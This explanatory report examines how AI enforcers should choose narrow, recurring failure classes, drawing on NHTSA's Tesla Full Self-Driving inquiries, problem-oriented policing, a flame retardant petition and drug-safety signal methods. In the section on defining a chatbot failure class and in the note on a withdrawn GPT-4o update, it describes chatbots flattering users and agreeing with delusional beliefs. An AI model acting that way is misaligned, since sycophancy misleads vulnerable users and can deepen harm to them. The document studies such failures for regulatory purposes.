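# Starting AI enforcement with narrow, recurring failures

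## The choice between a specific failure and a general concern

AI enforcement is the work of public authorities that investigate AI products already in use and, when they find a breach of the law, compel the company to change the product or pay a penalty. No authority has the staff to examine everything a modern AI system does, so each has to pick an entry point, the subject of its first investigation of a product or company. It can start from a failure class, a set of incidents in which the same kind of product does the same wrong thing under similar conditions, or from a general worry that the product is unsafe or too powerful. A worry about what a system could do, whether or not it has done it, is a capability concern.

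In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA asked whether the system breaks traffic laws, chiefly by driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes, how often it does so, and with what consequences. The agency focused on these specific failures rather than the general question of whether the system is safe.

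For the red lights, investigators have to establish whether the system detects the signal, whether it shows the driver the right colour, what warning it gives before it moves, and how long an attentive driver then has to brake. They can answer much of this for any one incident from logs and video. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, NHTSA told Tesla to supply a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This is still a lot of work, and in a response that NHTSA (2026) published, Tesla asked for more time because its staff still had 8,313 records to review by hand. But the inquiry can end, either because the agency finds no defect and closes the file, or because the maker carries out a recall, notifying owners and fixing the fault free of charge by repair or software update. Anyone can then check whether the cars still run red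 lights.

To investigate whether the system is safe, investigators would first have to decide whether to compare it with an average driver, an attentive one, a rival's system, or the same car with the software off. They would also need to know how much harm the system causes and prevents on every kind of road. Drivers are supposed to catch its errors, and when they avert a disaster, there is no crash to count. Tesla's own figures may undercount the worst crashes, according to a 2026 letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey. If a crash destroys the car's telematics, the equipment that reports back to Tesla, the car sends no data.

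Rare events also take a great deal of driving to measure. Americans die on the road at a little over one per 100 million miles driven. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5 per cent only when *rn* reaches about 3. So a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million. Nearly three million cars can cover that distance quickly, but a software update changes the product being tested, so strictly speaking the count starts again. The agency would therefore find it hard to name a result that would let it close such an investigation for good.

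The choice is about where to start. An agency that starts with red-light violations has not cleared the rest of the product, and it may widen the case later. On the first day of its investigation, NHTSA wrote that it might include other kinds of traffic violation if it found evidence of them. By December, its definition of the alleged defect listed railroad crossings separately. A case can start much smaller than this one, and the agency does not always choose the starting point. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition from a member of the public about Tesla's robotaxis, with four incident reports and no crashes.

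### Who can act, and with what power

NHTSA can demand information from makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment, and it can seek a recall when it finds a safety-related defect, meaning a fault in design, construction or performance that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. Most AI products have no such specialist agency. In the United States, bodies that enforce general consumer law handle much of the enforcement for chatbots, hiring tools and image generators.

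The largest of these is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test is specific to AI. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony before any lawsuit, and can then seek an order that binds the company for years. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence against the general ban, only for breaking an order or a specific rule.

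State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and most can ask a court for penalties on the first violation. They often act together, so a company may face the same complaint in a dozen states at once. Voters elect most of them, which matters for any argument about political neutrality.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its maker to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most AI systems built for particular uses, and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. The Act places extra duties on the makers of models above a capability threshold, which is a level of computing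 power or measured ability. The AI Office therefore has a stronger legal basis than the FTC for starting enforcement with a concern about a model's capabilities, before anyone is hurt.

Data protection regulators in the EU and the UK can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for mishandling personal data. Their power to order the company to stop processing the data may be stronger, since for a chatbot that can mean switching off the service in the regulator's country.

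### Enforcement, rulemaking and licensing

Enforcement means acting on a breach, while rulemaking and licensing apply earlier. In rulemaking, an authority sets duties for everyone who makes a kind of product. In licensing, a company needs permission before it may sell its product, as makers of new drugs do in the United States.

American car makers don't need prior approval. They certify that their own models meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The same day NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind Tesla's certification. According to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it will also consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Britain's approach to self-driving cars is closer to licensing. *Regulating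 autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the British certification schemes as including what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle.

A licensing authority has to address general concerns because it must approve or reject the whole product. Rule-makers have somewhat more room, but they must still consider every maker and every foreseeable use. Only an enforcer can address one part of a product's behaviour and leave the rest for later, so choosing where to start is mostly a problem for enforcers.

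### Goldstein, Sparrow and problems of middling size

The idea of starting narrow comes from policing. In *Improving Policing* (1979), Herman Goldstein, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argued that police departments had come to care more about staffing, equipment and response times than about whether the problems people called about improved. He called this the "means over ends" syndrome. One department sent out disguised officers as decoys for street robbers and arrested 216 people in sixteen weeks. By the unit's own judgment, more than half of those arrested would not have robbed anyone without the decoy.

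Goldstein's alternative, problem-oriented policing, begins by defining a specific problem. He thought that attacking problems under a heading such as "crime" or "violence" was "bound to be futile", and that the categories of the criminal code were little better. Arson includes vandalism by teenagers, fires set by people with severe psychological problems, insurance fraud, the destruction of evidence and intimidation by organised crime, and a measure that stops one of these may do nothing about the others. A department would do better to pick out a problem such as teenagers robbing elderly women of their purses at downtown bus stops just after dark. Officers would study that problem, look honestly at what the department already does about it, and only then choose a response, which need not be an arrest.

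Defining a problem too broadly can do damage. New York's police trained officers to mediate domestic disturbances without properly distinguishing cases in which husbands repeatedly beat their wives. In settling a lawsuit that followed, the department agreed not to mediate where a felony had occurred. Goldstein thought the episode had also weakened support for alternatives to arrest in milder cases, where they still made sense.

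Malcolm Sparrow, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, made a similar argument to regulators of every kind. Sparrow's *The Character of Harms* sums it up in the slogan "Pick Important Problems, and Fix Them." Sparrow observes that the problems agencies manage to fix are larger than a single incident and smaller than a general class of harm such as air pollution or motor accidents. One example is infants falling down stairs in baby-walkers. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepted that it could not justify a ban, so it worked towards a revised voluntary standard that made the walkers harder to tip over a stair edge. Emergency-room injuries involving walkers fell from about 25,000 a year in the early 1990s to 2,600 in 2005. Similarly, Dutch rail authorities found that a train had passed a red signal before nearly every derailment and collision, so they targeted the passing of red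 signals.

The Dutch case is also Sparrow's best reply to the complaint that this method means waiting for harm. An agency using it targets a pattern, which it can break at any point in the chain of events that leads to the accident.

In a talk to Australian and New Zealand regulators, reported in ANZSOG's *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (2023), Sparrow used hospitals to illustrate how specific a problem should be. An agency that sends inspectors on thousands of hospital visits because hospitals are dangerous workplaces is targeting risk, but it has not yet picked a problem, such as back injuries among nurses. Sparrow wants agencies to decide how they will measure success before they design a remedy, since otherwise they end up measuring whether they carried out their plan. He also wants them to close projects about as fast as they open them.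 In *The Character of Harms* (2008), he warns against starting from an agency's tools and then looking for problems to suit them. This warning applies with some force to AI, where a consumer agency may see misleading advertising in the same conduct that a safety agency would treat as a defect.

Ashby, Clemmow and colleagues report that studies consistently associate problem-oriented policing with sizable reductions in a wide range of crimes. But drawing on the views of 86 informed stakeholders, they conclude that police in England and Wales still do not practise it habitually after forty years. Sparrow (2012) reproduces a 1998 list of obstacles from Florida's environmental agency, which includes that many people regarded problem-solving as a soft alternative to enforcement.

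That suspicion has some merit. Goldstein and Sparrow wrote about solving problems, and they treated lawsuits as one tool among many. Their work supports the view that a narrow problem is easier to fix, but it offers much less support for the claims that a narrow case will do well before a judge or stay out of politics. Those claims need separate support.

### Three claims and two objections

Supporters of narrow entry points argue that such cases are tractable. With a precise definition, investigators know which records to demand, which miles to count and which repair to test. NHTSA's December letter defines the alleged defect, and most of the numbered requests that follow refer back to that definition. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) likewise argue that the more exactly policymakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the better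 the intervention is likely to work. A small team can finish a narrow case, and the result is a change to a product that people are using now.

Supporters also argue that narrow cases survive in court because a judge has little to decide. The agency has to show that the product did a particular thing, that it did so repeatedly, and that existing law forbids it. It does not have to forecast what future systems will do or explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A company whose cars run red lights can hardly claim it did not know they must stop. If the agency wins, the court can forbid a specific act, so the company can obey the order and the agency can check that it has.

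The remaining claim is that narrow cases are politically neutral. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree that a car should not run a red light. The rule predates the company and applies to every carmaker, and an official can defend the case without taking a side on how fast AI should advance.

One objection to starting with specific failures is that they may return, in the same or an altered form, after a case closes. A recall fixes a cracked brake hose by replacing it. But when a learned system runs a red light, the error may come from the same network that handles everything else on the road, and a patch can suppress that error while leaving its cause in place to produce a different one later. Critics call this whack-a-mole. *The cat and the sparrow*, a column for the software vendor Thentia, describes a common habit in regulatory reform of making changes that prevent an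 exact repeat of the last harm but leave open how to prevent the next one. The problem is worse with AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal that a user sets, because their behaviour can drift as their interactions accumulate, as Reed and colleagues note. Even if a company complied with every order, the agency could always be responding to the previous version of its system.

The other objection is that the gravest harms may never show a pattern first. Investigators need incidents to define, count and prove a class of failure, and a harm that is catastrophic the first time provides none in advance. If a model gives a terrorist working help with a pathogen, an agency that waits for repetition opens its first case after people have died. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective at managing risk when AI acts autonomously, and they want regulators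 to be proactive instead of reactive. The strongest form of the objection is that narrow cases do harm themselves, because they draw investigators and money towards the failures that are easiest to count, and because a steady run of closed cases can persuade the public that someone is watching for the other failures too.

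## How to define a failure class

An agency needs a written definition of a failure before it can count failures. A workable definition includes the behaviour, the conditions that trigger it, the products and versions covered, and the harm the behaviour causes or could cause.

NHTSA's document opening its red-light case covers all four in a few lines. The behaviour is breaking traffic law, and the condition is that Full Self-Driving (FSD) is switched on. The products are all Teslas equipped with the supervised or beta form of the system, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Under harm, NHTSA listed 58 incidents, 14 involving a crash or fire. In all, 23 people were hurt and nobody died.

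Most of the 58 incidents therefore ended without a crash. These still count because NHTSA defined the class by what the car did. If the definition had required a collision, the agency would have started with 14 incidents, and a car running a red light at an empty junction would not have counted.

The agency should also settle the definition before it counts incidents. Otherwise it can choose a definition that fits whichever incidents look worst, and mistake a coincidence for a pattern. It may revise the definition later, but then it has to recount every incident.

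### One chatbot at three widths

Deciding how wide the class should be is harder. For example, if a chatbot agrees with users who are losing touch with reality, an agency could open a case on one particular delusion, on delusions in general, or on the chatbot's tendency to agree with people.

The narrowest class might cover only conversations in which a user claims, without evidence, that relatives are poisoning their food, and the chatbot agrees. It would exclude conversations about a neighbour bugging the user's flat. Investigators need the transcripts and a test script. They can put the poisoning claim to the chatbot a few hundred times in different words and count how often it agrees. Relatives do occasionally poison people, so the definition also has to describe an acceptable answer, perhaps one that takes the fear seriously and suggests seeing a doctor without confirming the accusation.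 The company could fix this failure in days with an instruction or a filter about poisoning, but the chatbot might still agree with users who claim their flat is bugged.

A class that covers delusions in general would include both of these users, along with people who come to believe that they have overturned physics or that the chatbot is in love with them. Investigators would need a definition of delusion that clinicians can apply consistently and that excludes ordinary religious belief and novelists trying out a plot. Several clinicians would have to label the same sample of conversations so that the agency could check how often they agreed. The sample should include long conversations, because a chatbot may dispute a false belief at first and agree with it hours later. To fix the failure, the company would have to change how the model responds to signs of delusion on any subject, probably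 through further training. The agency could then test the changed model on delusions it had not shown the company.

The widest class is sycophancy, the researchers' term for a chatbot being too agreeable. It includes praising a bad poem, encouraging a doomed business plan, and dropping a correct answer because the user objected. Most of these incidents do little harm. To show that a chatbot agrees too much, investigators would have to establish how much agreement is right on every subject people bring to it, and consumer law sets no such standard. A fix would probably involve changing what the company rewards in training, since people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer answers that agree with them. That change would alter almost every conversation the chatbot has.

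The widest class may be the closest to the cause. If general agreeableness makes the chatbot agree about the poison, a company that fixes only the poison answers leaves the cause in place. Investigators should therefore ask about agreeableness. But if they made it the subject of the case, they would have to prove excessive agreeableness in thousands of harmless conversations to reach the few dangerous ones. The middle width looks best for this chatbot because a company can't satisfy it with a keyword filter and the agency can still test it.

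*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that this kind of definition also helps with. When a system is built for one task, such as screening job applicants, evaluators know what it is supposed to do and what inputs it will face, and they can repeat each other's measurements. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators fall back on benchmarks of general ability, which are often a poor guide to how it performs in real use.

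A failure class can replace the missing task. If the chatbot reinforces no delusion in 300 independent test conversations, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot reinforces delusions in fewer than about 1 per cent of such conversations. This holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Even then, 1 per cent may be far too many for a chatbot with millions of users.

### Classes defined by cause and by effect

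A definition can group incidents by what went wrong inside the product or by what the product did. Takata's airbag inflators, which could burst after heat and humidity degraded their propellant, are a class defined by cause. Once investigators know the cause, they can find every car with the part, including cars whose inflators haven't burst, and the remedy is to replace the part.

"Runs red lights" is a class defined by effect. Investigators can recognise an instance without knowing anything about the software, but the instances may have different causes. One car may misread the signal, while another reads it correctly but follows the light for the wrong lane. One repair may therefore not stop them all, as with Goldstein's arson cases.

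AI cases rely on effects because there is often no broken part to find. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusted together, and the same numbers produce both good and bad answers. The company's standing instructions to the model or a feature that remembers past conversations may also contribute to a failure. Engineers can sometimes make a failure rarer without being able to explain why it happened.

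Not knowing the cause of a failure may count against an AI case before it opens. According to the National Law Review, the inspector general who audits NHTSA found that its staff consider whether anyone has identified a potentially defective component or root cause when they decide which problems to pursue. The agency had no detailed guidance on how much weight to give this. The courts have been more lenient. Under a 1975 appeals ruling known as *Wheels*, NHTSA can prove a defect from a significant number of failures without identifying the engineering cause. An agency can also compare a product's failure rate with its rivals' without knowing the cause.

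An agency can also move from effect towards cause as it learns more. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a vehicle defect investigation, into crashes in glare, fog and similar conditions. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem vaguely, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately when visibility was poor. By the time NHTSA closed the evaluation in March 2026, it had traced the problem to the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the car's view is too poor and warn the driver, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

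The new wording identifies which function fails, but not why. In its December letter about red lights, NHTSA likewise told Tesla that it would assess whether FSD can detect signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them properly. For many AI products, an outside investigator probably won't be able to trace the cause any further than the function that failed.

### What counts as the same product

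An AI company may replace its model within weeks, whereas a brake hose fitted in 2019 is unchanged when the case ends. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too readily. If an agency had defined its class as failures by that version, the version would have been withdrawn before the agency's first letter arrived.

Defining the product as an exact version, meaning one set of model weights with its instructions and settings, gives the cleanest evidence. Investigators can repeat a test on that version as often as they like if the company has kept a copy, so an agency should order the company to preserve one at the outset. But the class no longer applies once the company replaces that version.

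An agency could instead define the product as the underlying model and track it through everything companies build on it. This would catch a fault that many products inherit. But Wang and colleagues point out that the same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and each use carries its own risks. Other firms can also train the model further (fine-tune it) without knowing how its maker built it, and the maker may not know what they want it for. Two products built on one model may therefore have no failures in common. Wang and colleagues think that rules aimed at the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and they recommend regulating uses and impacts instead.

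The most practical choice is usually the service as customers know it, whichever model is running behind it. NHTSA does something similar. It identified the products by the presence of FSD in the red-light case and listed the cars' model years in the visibility case, but it didn't specify a software version in either.

The company can object that incidents involving an old version are not evidence about the current one, and sometimes it will be right. An agency can respond by recording the version in every incident and running the same test on each new release. If the failure rate stays about the same, the agency has little reason to treat the new version as a different product. If the failure stops, the agency should find out what changed and may be able to close the case.

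### The flame retardant petition

Chemical regulators have argued for much longer about how broad a class should be. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has spent about a decade on one example, organohalogen flame retardants. These chemicals contain carbon bonded to bromine, chlorine or fluorine, and manufacturers add them to foam, fabric and plastic to meet flammability standards.

In 2015 a coalition that included the American Academy of Pediatrics and the International Association of Fire Fighters petitioned the CPSC to ban these chemicals as a class from children's products, upholstered furniture, mattresses and the plastic casings of electronics. The petition covered only additive, non-polymeric retardants. An additive retardant is not chemically bound to the material, so it can migrate from a sofa into household dust and then into people.

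The petitioners had deliberately chosen a wide class. One of them explains in *Green Science Policy Institute's CPSC Flame Retardant Petition* that it wanted to prevent "regrettable substitutions", in which a manufacturer replaces a condemned chemical with a close relative that is just as harmful. CPSC's *Project Plan* (2020) describes a likely example. The last US manufacturer of pentaBDE, a retardant in furniture foam, stopped making it in 2004 because of concerns that it persisted in the environment and built up in living things. One of its replacements was TDCPP, another organohalogen, which had increased tumours in rats in a 1981 study.

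CPSC staff recommended denying the petition. They thought the chemicals had little in common beyond containing a halogen and being used to suppress fire. There was too little data to judge the toxicity of many of them. Tests of dust and of people's bodies showed exposure to the chemicals but could not link that exposure to the products in the petition.

In September 2017 the commissioners overruled the staff three to two. Kaye (2017), in *Statement of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye on the Petition*, relied on a leading government toxicologist's judgment that every studied member of the class raised significant health concerns. Kaye also thought the law let the agency judge the class as a whole and create exemptions later if needed. Buerkle (2017), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Ann Marie Buerkle on the Decision*, dissented, calling the chemicals a "huge, unwieldy, amorphous group". The agency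 had already learned from phthalates, a much smaller family, that small differences between molecules could greatly change their health effects. Buerkle also doubted that making manufacturers replace many retardants at once would lead them to better substitutes.

The CPSC then asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to assess the hazards of the whole class. *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019) concluded that science did not support treating the chemicals as a single class. The National Academies committee had listed 161 of them and compared these with more than 1,000 similar chemicals. The 161 varied widely in structure and predicted biological activity, and their properties did not distinguish them from the comparison group.

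The National Academies committee sorted the 161 chemicals into 14 subclasses, based on chemical structure and predicted biological activity. The subclasses have between 4 and 22 members, and seven chemicals belong to two subclasses each. The committee advised the CPSC to keep subclasses as broad as the analysis allowed, because assessing hundreds of chemicals one at a time was unrealistic. It noted that regulators who worked that way had often treated untested chemicals as harmless. The Green Science Policy Institute presents the report as an endorsement of the class approach. That is partly fair, because the committee counted broad subclasses as a class approach, but it rejected the single class proposed in the petition.

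Chemicals in the same subclass can also give conflicting results. The National Academies committee found that some of the 22 organophosphates caused mutations in a standard bacterial test and others did not. It suggested several ways to handle such conflicts, including more testing, redrawing the subclass, or a policy decision to apply the most cautious finding to every member. So even after the chemistry is done, the agency has to decide how much disagreement within a class it will accept.

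The subclasses would not have stopped the substitution in furniture foam either. PentaBDE is a diphenyl ether and TDCPP is an organophosphate, so they fall into different subclasses. An agency that acted against the diphenyl ethers alone would have left manufacturers free to make the same switch. The petitioners were right that narrow classes invite substitution, although the wide class was not coherent, as the staff had said.

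Progress since then has been slow. CPSC's *Organohalogen Flame Retardant Chemicals Assessment* lists scope documents for all 14 subclasses, the last dated February 2024, and a contractor's July 2025 draft risk assessment for one, the organophosphates. Under the National Toxicology Program's *Organohalogen Flame Retardants RoC Protocol* (2025), federal scientists will also adapt the scheme to choose candidates for cancer reviews. But according to CPSC's *Flame Retardants*, the Commission has no rule against these chemicals in the four product groups, and its 2017 guidance is not binding.

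The breadth of the class is only part of the explanation. In 2020 the staff wrote that they needed an extra $1.5 million a year to complete the work, and Buerkle noted that an expert panel on the much smaller phthalate family had taken almost a decade. Still, because the petition was broad, the agency had to work out which chemicals belonged together before it could assess the danger of any of them.

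An AI agency can borrow the committee's test of whether the members of a class resemble one another and differ from what lies outside it. "Too agreeable" does badly on both counts, because it groups flattery about a poem with agreement about poison and is hard to separate from ordinary politeness. "Reinforcing delusions" does better, although clinicians will disagree about some conversations. The AI agency can also discover a badly drawn boundary much sooner than the toxicologists can, because its investigators can run a few hundred test conversations in a day, while a cancer study in rats takes two years.

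### Categories in AI incident databases

An agency would save work if it could take its classes from an existing list of AI failures. One of the largest collections is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Each entry has fields for the system's developer, its deployer and the people it allegedly harmed.

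Researchers have divided these incidents in several ways. Richards and colleagues sorted the victims into eight groups, including users, employees, organisations and members of the public. Others have sorted incidents by the ethical issue they raise, or by the task the AI was doing and the way it failed. A tracker run by MIT researchers uses seven broad domains of risk, such as misinformation or privacy and security.

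These categories suit research on the overall pattern of harm, but most are much too broad for a case. "Users" includes both the driver whose car ran a red light and the person whose chatbot agreed about the poison. In the MIT scheme, the chatbot would probably come under "overreliance and unsafe use", along with many unrelated products. Even "Tesla crashes", which Richards and colleagues identify as a typical kind of incident in the database, specifies a maker and a harm but not what the car did wrong.

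The entries also seldom contain enough detail for an agency to build a narrower class, because news reports rarely explain the technical failure. The database's editors have invited companies to add their own accounts, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents since then have a response of any kind. Richards and colleagues describe one much better documented case, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk in it, largely because public authorities had investigated and published their findings. Most other incidents have had no such investigation, so an agency can use the database to find candidates but will usually have to get the trigger and the software version from the company's records.

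## How agencies find a pattern in incident reports

After an agency defines a failure class, it has to find the incidents that belong in it. The two steps often overlap, since someone usually notices a run of similar reports before anyone writes a definition. A signal is a pattern in those reports strong enough to justify a closer look. It does not prove a fault, and many signals have innocent explanations.

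### What vehicle, drug and product regulators receive

Vehicle owners can complain to NHTSA online or by phone, and they filed about 78,000 complaints in 2014. They describe what happened and choose the part they think failed. Complaints often arrive early, but owners guess wrong about which part failed, and few can say whether the car or the driver was at fault.

Makers send NHTSA early warning reports every quarter. Congress required this in 2000, after Firestone tyres lost their treads at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, and more than 200 people died. A researcher at the insurer State Farm had told NHTSA about 21 such failures in 1998, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Larger makers must now list every claim that a vehicle caused a death or injury. They also report the number of warranty claims, complaints and dealer reports for each model and component. A jump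 in these totals can point to a brake problem, but it can't show what happened to any one car.

Since 2021, a standing order has also required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. As amended in 2025, it gives them five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report it if the system handed back control just before the collision. The order covers only crashes, so NHTSA had to learn of most of its red-light incidents in other ways, mainly from drivers.

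The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in a database long known as FAERS. Doctors and patients report voluntarily. Drug makers must forward the reports they receive, within 15 days if a reaction is serious and missing from the drug's label. Reports use terms from a standard medical dictionary, so a "heart attack" and a "myocardial infarction" are grouped under one heading. People can report a reaction without showing that the drug caused it.

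The CPSC can find injuries without relying on complaints. It collects emergency-room records from a sample of about 100 hospitals, where coders pick out the injuries that involve consumer products. Because it chose the hospitals at random, it can use the sample to estimate national totals, such as the yearly number of baby-walker injuries. The agency treats an estimate as unreliable if it is based on fewer than 20 cases or comes to fewer than 1,200 injuries. Hospital records seldom include a brand, so the CPSC can use them to identify a dangerous kind of product but usually not who made it. Complaints on the agency's public website do include the maker, which can comment on or dispute a report before the CPSC publishes it.

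### The proportional reporting ratio

FAERS does not record how many people took a drug without trouble, so it cannot show how often the drug causes a reaction. Analysts get round this by comparing reports with other reports. They ask whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all the others. This invented example has 7,000 reports:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
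|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under review | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Here the reaction accounts for 3 per cent of the reports on the drug and 1 per cent of the reports on other drugs, so the ratio is 0.03/0.01 = 3.

Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed a common screen in 2001. It flags a drug and a reaction if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. The drug has a seventh of all the reports, so if the two were unrelated it would have about a seventh of the 90 reports of the reaction, or 13. It has 30, which gives a chi-squared of about 27. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.9 to 4.6,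 so chance is a poor explanation.

The three-report minimum exists because a single report of a very rare reaction can produce an enormous ratio. FDA analysts have long used a related method that pulls a ratio towards 1 when it is based on few reports. Even so, a regulator that screens thousands of drugs against thousands of reactions will flag some pairs by chance.

A ratio of 3 does not mean that patients on the drug are three times as likely to have the reaction. If the drug treats heart disease, its patients were already more likely to have heart attacks. The ratio also changes when people change what they report. Suppose doctors get used to the drug's ordinary side effects and report them half as often, so b falls from 970 to 485. The ratio rises to 5.8, although nobody's risk has changed. It would also have risen to 5.8 if, instead, a television programme had prompted another 30 people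 to report the reaction. A real signal can also disappear. If another drug attracts 240 extra reports of the same reaction, the comparison share rises to 4.8 per cent and the ratio drops to 0.6.

The FDA had a problem of this kind with dabigatran, a blood thinner it approved in 2010. It soon received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, and few still reported it. The FDA then checked insurance claims, which let it count the people taking each drug, and found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A later study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran and more in the gut. The reports had reflected a real risk, but they were a poor way to compare the two drugs.

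### Missing denominators, publicity and under-reporting

The denominator is the amount of use against which an agency counts failures, such as miles driven or conversations held. In June 2022 NHTSA published about the first ten months of driver-assistance crashes reported under its standing order. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda 90. Many readers took these counts as a safety ranking, although they could not establish whether Tesla's system was more or less dangerous than Honda's. NHTSA had no figure for the miles that each maker's cars had driven with the system on. Tesla also learned of many crashes automatically from its cars, while other makers often had to wait for a customer to tell them.

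News coverage can produce a surge of reports without any change in the product. Complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyotas jumped after a fatal crash in California in August 2009 and the recall that followed. The cars had two mechanical faults: floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, and pedals that could stick. But many owners suspected the electronics, and NASA engineers who examined them for NHTSA found no electronic fault that would explain the complaints. Publicity also weakened the complaints NHTSA presented in court over General Motors' X-cars in the 1980s. An agency can partly allow for this by checking when each incident happened and giving more weight to reports that arrived before the coverage began.

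Most incidents never reach a regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reporting and put the median rate of under-reporting at 94 per cent. This distorts the reporting ratio because people report what surprises them. If every drug and reaction were under-reported at the same rate, all four numbers in the table would shrink in proportion and the ratio would not change. But a rash that appears an hour after the first pill is likely to be reported, while a heart attack in an elderly smoker two years into treatment probably isn't. Reports are therefore worst at revealing a product that makes a common harm somewhat more common. This is a particular problem with chatbots, since depression and delusions were common long before chatbots existed.

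### How agencies rank signals, and what the 2015 audit found

Screening produces more signals than investigators can follow up, so agencies rank them by severity and frequency. NHTSA considers how badly a failure could hurt someone and how often it occurs, ideally measured as a rate per vehicle and compared with similar models. A steering failure that affects a few cars can therefore rank above a broken radio that affects thousands. The CPSC sorts hazards into three classes, with Class A for those likely to cause death or grievous injury, or very likely to cause serious injury.

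When agencies rank signals, it is safer to keep severity and frequency separate and make officials explain why a signal moved up or down. If an agency multiplies the two instead, the order depends on the scale chosen for severity. Scoring a death at 100 points and a bruise at 1, for example, treats 100 bruises as equal to a death. Officials should also check the trend, because a part that fails with age may have a low failure rate in its first years.

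Ranking reports helps little if screeners have already thrown out the important ones. In June 2015 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General published an audit of NHTSA's screening, prompted by a fault in General Motors cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt. The ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

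The auditors found that one employee read every complaint first, about 330 a day in 2014, and passed on roughly a tenth. In the early warning reports, makers sorted failures into 24 broad categories and had considerable freedom in choosing among them, so the same fault could be reported under different categories. NHTSA did little to check that the reports were complete. Its staff ran statistical tests on the totals without first working out what results to expect if there were no defect, so they couldn't tell a meaningful rise from ordinary variation. Screeners also lacked training in statistics and in some of the vehicle systems they were responsible for.

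NHTSA had held good evidence for years. A Wisconsin state trooper's report from 2007 linked a fatal Cobalt crash to the ignition switch, but the employees who reviewed it missed the connection. That same year, a division chief proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to deploy, and a panel turned it down because it saw no clear trend. Staff were looking at the airbags when the cause was in the ignition, and they did not understand well enough how the ignition affected the airbags. More complaints would not have given them that understanding. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations.

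### What AI agencies can see

Outside vehicles, no AI regulator receives a comparable stream of reports. The AI Incident Database is an attempt to fill part of that gap. It was inspired by the shared accident records that helped make flying safer, but it has no specialist investigators like those in aviation. Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 press reports in it, with between one and 58 for each incident, so counting reports can make a single event look like many. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active are current or former editors, so a rise in incidents may only reflect an editor having more time to submit reports.

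Some collections also include events that no enforcer would count as failures. For example, the OECD's international monitor includes *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), which concerns a government's decision to restrict access to a model that had not itself failed. Investigators can get ideas from such collections, but agencies shouldn't calculate failure rates from them.

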